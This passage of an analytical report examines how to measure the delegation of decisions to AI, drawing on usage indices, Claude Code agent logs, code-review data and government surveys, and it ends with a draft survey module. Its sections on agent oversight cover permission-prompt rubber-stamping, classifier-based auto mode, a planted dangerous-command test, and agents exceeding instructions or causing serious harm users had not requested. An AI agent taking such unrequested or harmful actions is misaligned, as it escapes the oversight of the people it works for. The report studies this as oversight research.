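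| Messages seeking information | July 2024 | Mid-2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | 14% | 24% | +10 points |
| Signals, October 2026 release | 16.7% | 18.3% | +1.6 points |

The study and Signals used the same classifier instructions and covered the same company's users over almost the same months. But the study took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, whereas Signals samples a million messages a month. Under the study's method, a conversation of 60 messages counts the same as a conversation of two, so the sampling may explain part of the difference. OpenAI also revised the earlier months of Signals for the October release.

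A measure of delegation would require the same choice of unit. If a lender has Claude decide 3,000 loans in separate API calls, and an officer decides one large loan after a long conversation with Claude, delegated decisions make up nearly all the records. If the lender instead sent all 3,000 applications in a single batch, they would count as one record, even though Claude would still be deciding the same loans.

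### OpenAI's counts of agent use

Because Signals excludes Codex, OpenAI studies it separately. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Each week, more than 10% of users run three or more agents at once. The share of individual users who submit at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

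These figures are more relevant to delegation than counts of chatbot messages, since someone running three agents can't watch every step each one takes. But they measure the size of the tasks people hand over, and a long task need not include a consequential decision. For example, an agent might do the equivalent of two working days of reformatting old invoices.

OpenAI also counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens as in November 2025. Virtualization Review (2026) notes that output tokens do not equal completed work and that the study's strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's own staff, whom the researchers describe as atypical.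 Tokens are an even poorer guide to decisions, because a model can decline a loan in one word but needs thousands to draft a contract that a lawyer will then review.

### Microsoft's studies

In its January edition, Anthropic cites a finding by Microsoft's researchers that people in lower-income countries use AI more for school, while people in higher-income countries use it more for leisure. This agrees with Anthropic's own results for coursework and personal use. Anthropic also cites an "AI applicability score" for occupations by Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) as related to its own estimates of how much of each job Claude can do.

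The pattern across countries is more credible because it appears in data from two companies with different customers and products. But neither the purpose of a conversation nor the applicability of AI to a job shows whether a person or an AI makes the decisions. For example, AI could be well suited to assessing loans in a country where every lender still requires a loan officer to assess them.

### Who are the users?

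Each index covers one developer's customers, and the mix of customers changes. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer ChatGPT requests over the period that Signals covers. This share can fall without any drop in work use if personal use grows faster.

New users can shift the measures of automation in the same way. In the February data, Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to use it in directive ways. Suppose experienced users are directive in 30% of their conversations and newcomers in 40%. If newcomers' share of conversations doubled from 30% to 60%, the overall directive share would rise from 33% to 36% even if nobody changed their habits.

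People who move to another product have a similar effect. Suppose that 45 of every 100 chat conversations are automated, and that the people responsible for 10 of those 45 switch to an agent. The automated share of chats would fall to 35 out of 90, or 39%, even though these users had begun to delegate more. If the people who left had been collaborating with the AI instead, the share would rise. Following the same accounts across all of a developer's products would avoid both problems, and developers have the records to do it.

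The task in a message does not reliably indicate the user's occupation. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from US users and found that 43.5% of occupation-specific messages concerned tasks associated with another occupation. A message about assessing a loan could come from a loan officer or from a shop owner who wants to know whether the bank will turn her down, so a rise in such messages would not show that lenders were delegating anything to AI.

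### Can a model label conversations accurately?

Both companies classify conversations with their own models and have only limited evidence on how often the labels are right. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 study, notes that the researchers validated their classifiers on 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed. If a classifier agreed with people on 90% of those conversations, the margin of error on that rate would be about five percentage points either way.

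Anthropic checked its newer measures, including autonomy, against a human researcher's labels on a small set of chats that users had submitted with feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. It acknowledges that neither sample fully represents real traffic.

Anthropic responds to doubts about accuracy by saying that its measures are "directionally accurate", that no single one is exact, and that several imperfect measures together can still be informative. It also cites outside evidence that its estimates of the education needed to understand users' prompts rise with the actual education of workers in the matching occupations, and that its estimates of how long software tasks take correlate with the time people spent on them.

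This is a reasonable defence for comparing occupations or countries. A constant error also distorts a trend only to a limited extent, because it affects every edition alike. The defence is weaker for autonomy, because neither outside check covers who made the decisions. It is weaker still when the labelling model changes between editions.

Both companies also sell the products they measure, and could gain from showing either that AI helps workers or that it can do whole jobs by itself. They publish much of their data and the wording of their classifiers' instructions, so outsiders can check some of the work, but they can't relabel the original conversations, which remain private.

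### What happens to the output?

Two lenders could send Claude identical loan applications through the API. At one, an officer reads Claude's recommendation and the file before deciding, while at the other, software sends Claude's answer straight to the applicant. Anthropic would receive the same requests and return the same replies, so no classifier could distinguish the two lenders using those records.

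The success rates in the January edition suggest that much happens outside the records. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 49% of API records, compared with 67% of chats. Firms would be unlikely to let so many failures take effect, so either people or other software are catching some of them, or the single exchanges in the API sample make the work look worse than it is. The records don't show which explanation is right.

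Evidence from inside a company can fill some of this gap. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to monitor.

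Anthropic is an extreme case, but output per reviewer could be a leading indicator elsewhere, like the minutes an officer spends on each file. A developer could see that the number of the lender's recommendations had doubled, but only the lender would know how many officers were reading them.

In its June edition, Anthropic acknowledges that usage data "only carries so much information" and that the way it classifies Claude's work will have to keep changing. Its economists have also begun using interviews alongside the user survey. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes a November 2026 report based on 66 conversations at 58 US business customers. The researchers chose these customers for variety, not to represent all firms. One company had tried to double the output of its expert reviewers by automating approvals. The reviewers resisted,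 and managers considered offering them gift cards to cooperate.

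## What do agent logs show about who approves and decides?

Unlike usage indices, agent logs cover what happens after the model's reply. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code works through tool calls, which are requests to act outside the conversation, such as editing a file or running a command. The log can record each action the agent proposed, whether a person approved it, when a person interrupted, and how long the agent ran on its own.

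Agent logs can record individual approvals and rejections, which a survey could not collect. A programmer who approved 140 agent actions in one day can't say a month later how many she rejected, and the manager who answers the survey for her firm never saw any of the requests. A log can show that she clicked "approve" two seconds after a request appeared, but not whether she read it.

People can check an agent's work before it acts, by answering a permission prompt; while it works, by interrupting; or afterwards, by reviewing the result. Skipping the permission prompt doesn't always mean delegating the decision, because a person may still review the result before it takes effect. For example, if an agent rewrites some code, a colleague might read it before customers use it. But if the agent deletes a customer database, a later review can't prevent the deletion.

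### Approvals, interruptions and run length

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions in Claude Code and the company's API. For Claude Code, it measures turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

| Measure | Start of the comparison | End of the comparison |
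|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds |

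The growth was in the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly stable. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users were also trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work.

Turn length would be an unreliable warning sign on its own. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of Claude Code users doubled. Anthropic suggests that the new users changed the mix of sessions and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. A faster model also shortens turns without changing who makes the decisions.

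### Do experienced users oversee less?

The rise in automatic approval looks like a loss of oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users let Claude act without asking in twice as many sessions as less experienced users, and that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

Anthropic interprets the same figures as a change in how users oversee Claude. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop Claude halfway. Experienced users let it run and interrupt it when something goes wrong. On this view, users can oversee Claude without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

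The rise in interruptions is consistent with a change in how users supervise agents, but it doesn't show that they are watching more closely. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns in sessions where they approve each action, and 21% in sessions with automatic approval. If 20% of sessions have automatic approval and all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate is 5%. If the share of automatic sessions rises to 40%, the overall rate is 9%. These invented rates reproduce Anthropic's results with no change in the interruption rate for either kind of session.

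Some interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000, 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%).

The experienced users are also an unusual group. The approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before then. Tracking every account from its first session, including those that become inactive, would avoid this bias.

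### Outside evidence on the same agent

Independent researchers now have their own logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who installed a tool that publishes their work with coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release of that dataset with logs from a second tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions. Both collections include the users' prompts, the agents' replies and the tool calls, so other researchers can reread and relabel them, which they can't do with Anthropic's records.

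Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from software companies that are customers of Jellyfish, which sells tools for measuring engineering work.

| Claude Code turns | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues | Jellyfish Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds | 1 minute |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes | 55 minutes | 94 minutes |
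| Turns that users interrupt | About 5% to 9% | 3.5% to 5.2% | Not separable from added instructions |

In all three sources, most turns are very short and a few are very long. The sources differ on how often the agent checks with its user. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted.

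In the public logs, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, usually by correcting the agent or reporting a failure once its turn had ended, which an interruption rate doesn't count. They did so about as often in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. Those sessions grew from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. These developers have handed over nearly all the writing without accepting whatever the agent produces. However, developers who choose to publish their sessions may be more attentive than most.

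Developers kept 59% of the code that agents wrote, and 65% in sessions where agents wrote almost all the code. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could reflect better code or less scrutiny.

Long runs do not always involve much decision-making. Jellyfish Research describes one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another that did little except check something every ten minutes. It also reports that 83% of the longest turns had little human involvement, but this follows partly from defining a turn as a stretch between human inputs. A programmer who silently read every line as the agent worked would look the same as one who was away.

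### Who makes the decisions in a session?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) addresses who decides more directly than the Economic Index, which gives each conversation a single autonomy rating from 1 to 5. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model lists the meaningful decisions in each session, sorts them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run), and attributes each one to the user or to Claude.

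On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt.

This division of labour would offer little protection if the lender adopted it. The board could write the lending rules and choose the acceptable level of risk, which are planning decisions, and leave the model to apply the rules to each applicant. People would then make most of the planning decisions, while the model approved or declined every loan. The count also treats all decisions equally, so choosing a file's name could weigh as much as choosing to delete a file.

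It is hard to tell who made a decision even within a session. In its February study, Anthropic found that 35% of Claude's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches. A user who always picks the first option has only formal authority over those decisions, and a reader cannot reliably tell from the transcript whether the user chose out of habit or agreed after careful thought.

Users whom the classifier rated as experts in the task handed over more of the work, with each prompt leading to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. They also achieved verified success more often, backed by evidence in the session such as passing tests. Handing over a lot of execution therefore doesn't by itself show that people can no longer do or judge the work. Today's experts could still lose those abilities if they stop practising, but a study of separate sessions can't detect that.

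Over the seven months, sessions spent operating software, such as deploying it or running data pipelines, grew from 14% to 21% of the total, while those spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. This matters because an action on a running system can affect customers immediately, whereas a bug fix usually doesn't reach them until someone releases it.

The study has two important limits. First, Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, in which software starts the agent and no person takes part in the conversation. It describes such use as a substantial share of activity, and people are least likely to be making decisions in these sessions. Second, a model assigned the labels by reading each transcript. Anthropic checked the labels against automatic records and a stronger model, but says many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to serve as a standard.

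### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic concludes that many users click through the prompts by reflex, which would mean that a high approval rate is not evidence that people closely supervise the agent.

Like the lender's override rate, the 97% approval rate is ambiguous on its own. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% deserved refusal. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do refuse when the question is broad enough to be worth their attention. This fits the finding that people make most planning decisions themselves.

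To find out how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Pistillo and colleagues propose this kind of planted-flaw test.

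The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to justify removing the prompts, and it benefits commercially if customers let its agent work for longer. Outsiders can't check the 97% or the 39% against the underlying records.

Independent evidence nevertheless supports the same conclusion. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the actions that exceeded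 the agent's instructions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

People who approve an agent's requests carelessly may still check its work in other ways. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 69.2% said they stepped in while the agent was working, and 52.3% said they checked the result at the end. But 40.2% also said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, described testing whether the code worked and shipping it without reading any of it, and the log of that session could still contain a human approval for every request.

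### The change of default

When Anthropic ran its February study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic first offered an alternative, auto mode, as an optional research preview, announced in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had set a different default. In late October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

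In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI classifier screens the agent's tool calls in place of the user. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

The change altered what the automatic approval rate measured. Before August, a session ran without manual approval because someone had chosen that, but afterwards it could also happen because someone had left the default setting alone. Suppose users had chosen automatic approval in 30% of sessions, and 80% of the remaining sessions then moved to the new default. The rate would rise to 86% even if no user had become more trusting. This would be a break in the series, like the one the Census Bureau caused by rewording its question.

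Unlike a new survey question, a new default changes behaviour as well as measurement, because the classifier now approves actions that people used to approve. One product decision can therefore change oversight at thousands of firms in a day, and their managers might not think of it as their firm's decision. Anyone monitoring delegation should track the default settings of widely used agents as well as the usage figures.

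Analysts could still separate users' choices from the effect of the default setting. Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for Enterprise and API customers, so comparing their sessions with those on the other plans, before and after August 14, would give a rough estimate of the default's effect. The share of users who switch back to manual approval would also help. Analysts would also need to count approval by a person, approval by a classifier, and no check separately. Before the change, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses approval prompts entirely, and for those sessions auto mode adds a check.

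More delegation may also have made the agent safer. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Anthropic's safety systems also flagged some real sessions in May and June. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and the sample contained only flagged sessions.

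### Who reviews the code before release?

Teams usually submit code changes as pull requests, which are proposals to alter the shared code that someone reviews and then merges. Even if a programmer ignores every permission prompt, a colleague may still read the result at this step. Records of reviews and merges are better evidence about delegation than records of permission prompts, because merged code usually goes on to take effect.

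Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) analyses records from 22,000 developers and compares each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use. In the quarters of highest use, teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review, and the median review took five times as long. Both changes would be expected if teams produced code faster than reviewers could check it. But developers also merged 16.2% more pull requests overall. If the 31.3% figure is a count per developer and not a share of all merged pull requests, the share rose by only about 13%.

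Across more than 1,300 companies in the August 2026 edition of Jellyfish's *AI Engineering Trends*, AI was the only reviewer of 0.7% of merged pull requests at the median company and of at least 3.5% at the companies that rely most on AI-only review. These rates look low partly because pull requests merged without any review don't count as AI-only review.

In public projects, code that agents submit is merged without a human reviewer far more often. Amplifying found that 54.5% of 268 agent-submitted pull requests, merged between mid-July and mid-August 2026, had no human reviewer. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about six percentage points. Many public projects have only one or two maintainers, who may read a change before merging it without leaving a formal review.

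People still reject much of AI's work when deciding whether to merge it. Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, a podcast from the software analytics company LinearB, that pull requests written with AI's help merge at less than half the rate of those written without it. Some of the unmerged pull requests may have been abandoned rather than rejected, but a 97% approval rate at the permission prompt doesn't mean that 97% of an agent's work goes into use.

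Faros, Jellyfish and LinearB sell products for monitoring software teams, so they gain when managers worry about review. They have less reason than Anthropic to favour automatic approval. Their records cover what happens after the agent finishes.

### How far can coding stand for other work?

Most of the evidence comes from coding because people use agents most there. In Anthropic's February study, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on the company's API, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

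Coding is also unusually easy to supervise. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and restore that version if it fails. Anthropic warns that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it, so trust could develop more slowly or oversight could take a different form.

A programmer often learns within minutes that a change has broken something. A lender learns that it approved a bad loan only when the borrower stops paying, perhaps two years later, and it may never learn that it turned away a good borrower. Stepping in when something goes wrong is therefore a reasonable way to supervise a coding agent, but a loan officer supervising a lending agent would have nothing to react to when it made a mistake.

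There is much less evidence from outside coding. Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls across its API had some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. However, they exclude any later review in the customer's own systems.

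Anthropic also judged that only 0.8% of the API actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The lender's refusals would also count. But the study sampled individual tool calls, so a coding agent that edits files 500 times has 500 times as many chances of appearing in the sample as a lending agent that sends one refusal. The share of organisations that let agents take irreversible actions could therefore be far higher than 0.8%.

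## Which surveys already ask who decides, and what could be borrowed?

Two official surveys already ask employers how their organisations make decisions. The US Census Bureau has asked manufacturers whether the plant or headquarters decides on hiring, pay and prices. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has asked managers which of their tasks software now does. Neither survey can detect delegation to AI, but a survey designed to do so could reuse some of their questions.

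*From Automation to Augmentation* reviewed 14 papers on how organisations divide decisions between people and AI and found no validated measure of that division for a whole firm, so an early-warning panel would have none to copy. Existing instruments measure how much autonomy workers feel they have, or how much the technology can do alone.

### The survey of management practices

The Census Bureau ran its Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS) for 2010, 2015 and 2021. The survey covers only manufacturing, and the Bureau sends the form to individual plants, where managers know how the work is done.

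The draft form for the second round, the Census Bureau's *2015 Management and Organizational Practices Survey* (2015), includes the question "where were decisions on hiring permanent full-time employees made for this establishment?" The possible answers are only at the plant, only at headquarters, at both, or somewhere else. The same four answers apply to decisions on pay rises of at least 10%, new products, prices and advertising. A final question is how much the plant could spend on a capital asset "without prior authorization from headquarters", with five brackets from under $1,000 to $1 million or more.

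These questions are more specific than anything in BTOS or Eurostat's survey, because each one is about a particular decision. The spending question also covers whether a decision needs prior approval and how much money is involved. But the answer options are locations, so they don't show whether a person or software makes the decision. If a manager at headquarters set a plant's prices, the plant would answer "only at headquarters", and it could give the same answer after software there replaced the manager.

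Another question is how much the plant's decisions rely on data, with answers from not at all to "entirely". A manager who studies the sales figures every morning before setting prices could answer "entirely", and so could a manager at a plant where software sets the prices and nobody looks at them.

*The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)* (Buffington, Herrell and Ohlmacher, 2016) reports that when the Bureau tested the form, respondents often found the data questions vague. Most worked in finance, so many thought only of financial data, and many could not separate having data from using it. The Bureau had added two of these questions to the 2010 form after its test interviews ended. Despite the problems, it kept their wording in 2015 so that the two rounds would be comparable.

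In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2021), the Census Bureau then proposed dropping five of the six data questions, including those two, and adding nine about uses of data related to AI. So because the Bureau skipped the first test, it got two rounds of vague answers and then lost the series. Anyone writing questions about delegation should test them before the first round, because fixing them later breaks the series.

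The 2021 sample had about 53,500 plants, of which 67.6% responded, according to the Census Bureau's *Methodology*. Plants had to answer by law, which probably explains much of why the response rate was higher than the roughly 10% for BTOS. The sample left out about 187,000 small and medium-sized manufacturers with a single site. Plants with headquarters on site also skip the questions about where decisions are made, so the survey provides little information about who decides in small firms.

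MOPS is also far too slow to give early warning. The Census Bureau published the 2021 results in April 2023, in *New Data on Structured Management Practices for Manufacturing Establishments Now Available*. The main result was a score for how formal and frequent a plant's use of management practices such as tracking performance and setting targets is. The Bureau calculates it from 16 other questions, so the score would not change if a plant handed its pricing to software.

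McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied AI in manufacturing with data on about 28,500 plants from a mandatory Census survey, apparently the 2021 MOPS. They found that 22.8% of plants used AI in some way in 2021, but the rate was far lower after weighting plants by how intensively they used it. A yes-or-no question about delegation would have the same weakness, because a firm that let AI make one minor decision would count as much as a firm that let it make thousands.

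### The survey of software that manages workers

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) defines algorithmic management as software used "to fully or partially automate tasks traditionally carried out by human managers". The survey lists 15 uses in three groups. The table gives the share of managers whose firms have such tools, as reported in the OECD's summary of the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

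| What the software does | Examples from the list | Four European countries | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructs workers | Allocates schedules, assigns clients | 69% | About 90% | 25% |
| Monitors workers | Tracks work speed, location or fatigue | 67% | About 90% | 32% |
| Evaluates workers | Sets targets, rewards or sanctions performance | 35% | About 90% | 11% |

Several of the 15 uses name a decision and give some idea of the stakes. Across all six countries, 14% of managers reported software for sanctioning poor performance, and 23% reported software for rewarding good performance. The gap is plausible because firms have more to fear from a wrong sanction than from a wrong bonus.

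The words "fully or partially" are the weakness. Suppose one warehouse has software that lists late workers for a supervisor to speak to, and another has software that docks their pay without anyone's approval. Both warehouses have a tool for sanctioning poor performance, but only the second has delegated the decision. The tools also don't have to use AI.

The American results are hard to take at face value. More than three quarters of US managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools, and very few reported fewer than eight. The OECD attributes its high adoption rates to the breadth of its definition, but that can't explain the difference between countries, because the definition was equally broad in Germany, where the overall rate was 78%. Some American respondents may have agreed with every item on the list. Asking respondents to name one of the products, or adding a tool that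 doesn't exist, would show how many did.

Other answers bear on delegation indirectly. Among managers who use the tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic, which makes its recommendations difficult to review. Yet 60% of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions, partly because they felt they had more autonomy.

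Nearly 90% of the managers said their firms had at least one measure to govern the tools, such as guidelines, audits, a complaints channel or consultation with workers. A firm could have all of these and still let software dismiss people before anyone reviewed their cases.

Workers could also be surveyed, although they may know less than their managers. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* describes a survey of about 1,400 workers by the trade union federation and a German foundation. Its headline describes one in three as "left in the dark". A worker can report that her shifts changed overnight but often can't tell whether a supervisor approved the change.

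| Test | MOPS | OECD survey |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the decision? | Yes, six of them | For some of the 15 uses |
| Does a person review it first? | Only whether headquarters must approve spending | No |
| How often do people change the outcome? | No | No |
| What is at stake? | Partly, through the spending limit and the 10% pay rise | Partly, since sanctions matter more than schedules |
| Could the firm take the decision back? | No | No |

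### Public registers of government AI

Public registers could cover some of the government bodies that BTOS and Eurostat's survey leave out. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, with limited exceptions. They also report any waivers they have granted from the government's AI rules, and combined information on certain widely used commercial products.

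The current rules come from M-25-21, a 2025 OMB memorandum. Its main category is "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This category is a better guide to stakes than anything in the business surveys, but it doesn't distinguish AI that recommends from AI that decides. If software recommends stopping a benefit and a caseworker agrees, the software's output may be a principal basis for the decision whether or not she read the file.

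Trends in the register also need careful interpretation. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) applied an earlier memorandum, which had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety. A change in the number of serious uses between the two years could come from the new category rather than new software.

The federal inventory counts uses rather than decisions, so a tool that transcribes meetings counts the same as a system that assesses two million claims a year. Agencies report some common commercial products only in combined form, so a caseworker who asks a general chatbot whether to refuse a claim would be hard to find. The inventory also excludes state and local governments, which run many benefit programs and schools.

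The unit of reporting is the most useful thing to borrow. Each entry covers one use, so an official can state when a person reviews that system's output. A bank with 40 AI systems could not give one answer for all of them. Listing every system would be too much work for most firms in a statistical survey, so asking about one business function at a time is a reasonable compromise.

### A draft module for BTOS

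A short module could follow the AI supplement's grid of 15 business functions, starting with one question for each function where the firm has used AI in the last six months:

1. Which best describes the decisions that AI made or recommended in this function in the last six months?
   - Some or all took effect before a person had reviewed them
   - A person reviewed each one before it took effect
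   - AI did not make or recommend any decisions
   - Don't know
2. What kinds of decision were they? Select all that apply.
   - Selecting people, for example for jobs, shifts or dismissal
   - Approving or refusing applications, claims or requests
   - Setting prices or other terms
   - Ordering goods or services
   - Other (please describe)
3. Of all this business's decisions of this kind, about what share took effect before a person had reviewed them?
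   - Under 10%
   - 10% to 49%
   - 50% to 99%
   - All
   - Don't know
4. Of every 100 decisions of this kind that AI made or recommended, about how many did people change?
   - 10 or more
   - 2 to 9
   - 1 or none
   - We don't keep track
5. If the AI stopped working today, could your present staff make these decisions within a week, without other AI?
   - Yes, all of them
   - Some of them
   - No
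   - Don't know

Firms that choose either of the first two answers to question 1 would go on to questions 2, 4 and 5. Only those that choose the first answer would see question 3. A firm that marks several kinds of decision would answer the later questions about whichever comes first on the list. The list starts with decisions about people so that a firm that uses AI both to reject job applicants and to order paper would report on the applicants.

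#### Question 1: review

The wording "which best describes" and the idea of prior approval both come from MOPS. The answers that let a respondent skip ahead are at the end of the list. Buffington and colleagues explain that the Bureau uses this order so that people read every option and have less opportunity to shorten the form by answering inaccurately.

Respondents could misread both "review" and "decisions". Some will count a monthly audit as review. Others will take "decisions" to mean what the board does, and say that AI only applies the firm's rules. A lender that took this view could report no AI decisions even if its model rejected 500 applicants a day.

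Interviewers could test for both mistakes by giving respondents short descriptions of firms, including the lender at each of its four stages, and asking which answer fits each. They could then ask each respondent to describe the last such decision at her own firm, including who opened the file and when. If several respondents count the monthly audit as reviewing the decision, the question should ask about opening the file instead.

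#### Question 2: the kind of decision

The named decisions follow MOPS, and the item on selecting people reflects the OECD's list of management tasks. The categories will overlap. A lender that approves a loan also sets an interest rate, and a spam filter technically refuses messages. In test interviews, respondents should give an example for every box they tick, and the interviewer should note how many examples belong elsewhere. If most of the examples under "approving or refusing" were spam filters, the question would need an instruction to leave them out.

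#### Question 3: the share

This question is there because McElheran and colleagues found that the share of plants using any AI greatly overstates how intensively plants use it. The main risk is that respondents calculate the percentage from the wrong total. A lender whose AI decides 80% of its applications on its own should answer 80%, but some respondents will count only the applications that AI decided and answer 100%. Others will report AI's share of the money lent.

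Asking respondents to work out their answer aloud would reveal which base they used. The brackets should also help people who are reluctant to give an estimate. In the MOPS tests, many people hesitated to put inexact forecasts on an official form, perhaps because their jobs involved reporting exact financial figures.

#### Question 4: changes

The closest existing question is from Epoch AI, which asked workers how much they edited AI's output. The panel's question is about changes to the decision instead. Respondents might still count changes to wording, or leave out decisions that the firm reversed after a complaint. The interviewer could ask what changed in the last few cases and compare the answer with any records the firm keeps.

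The answers are numbers, without labels such as "rarely", because labels caused another problem in the MOPS tests. An early draft described a production target as "somewhat easy" if the plant hit it 90% to 99% of the time. Respondents objected that they could hit even a hard target that often. A low rate of changes is just as ambiguous, so the form shouldn't label it.

"We don't keep track" is a useful answer, because a firm that chooses it can't know whether its reviewers are becoming less careful.

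#### Question 5: taking the decision back

No large survey offers a model for this question, so it needs the most testing. People could take "within a week" to mean clearing a week's backlog, or assume that the firm could hire temporary workers or switch to another AI supplier. The words "present staff" and "without other AI" should prevent some of these misreadings. Optimism is harder to prevent, but an interviewer could check for it by asking who would make the decisions and when each of those people last made one unaided. The question isn't working if a respondent has answered "yes, all of them" but can't think of anyone.

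#### An optional question on money

A sixth question could be adapted from MOPS: what is the largest amount that AI can commit in a single decision without a person's prior approval? The MOPS brackets would work unchanged. A lender that let its model decide loans under $10,000 would choose $1,000 to $9,999, and would move up a bracket if it raised the limit to $25,000. The limit is usually a written rule, so a finance manager is likely to know it. The question would not apply to decisions that involve no money, such as rejecting a job applicant.

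The testing can be small. The Census Bureau's *2021 Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)* (2021) reports that the Bureau interviewed 36 respondents in two rounds for the 2021 survey. Among other changes, it split complicated questions into simpler ones and reduced the number of answer categories. A similar number of interviews would probably expose the worst problems in this module, if some of the respondents worked in lending, recruitment or purchasing and not only in finance.

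### The lender's answers

The lender's four stages, which an adoption question can't tell apart, give different answers in the module.

| Question | Drafts memos | Recommends, officer signs | Decides small loans | Decides all loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Review | No decisions made or recommended | A person reviewed each one | Some or all took effect first | Some or all took effect first |
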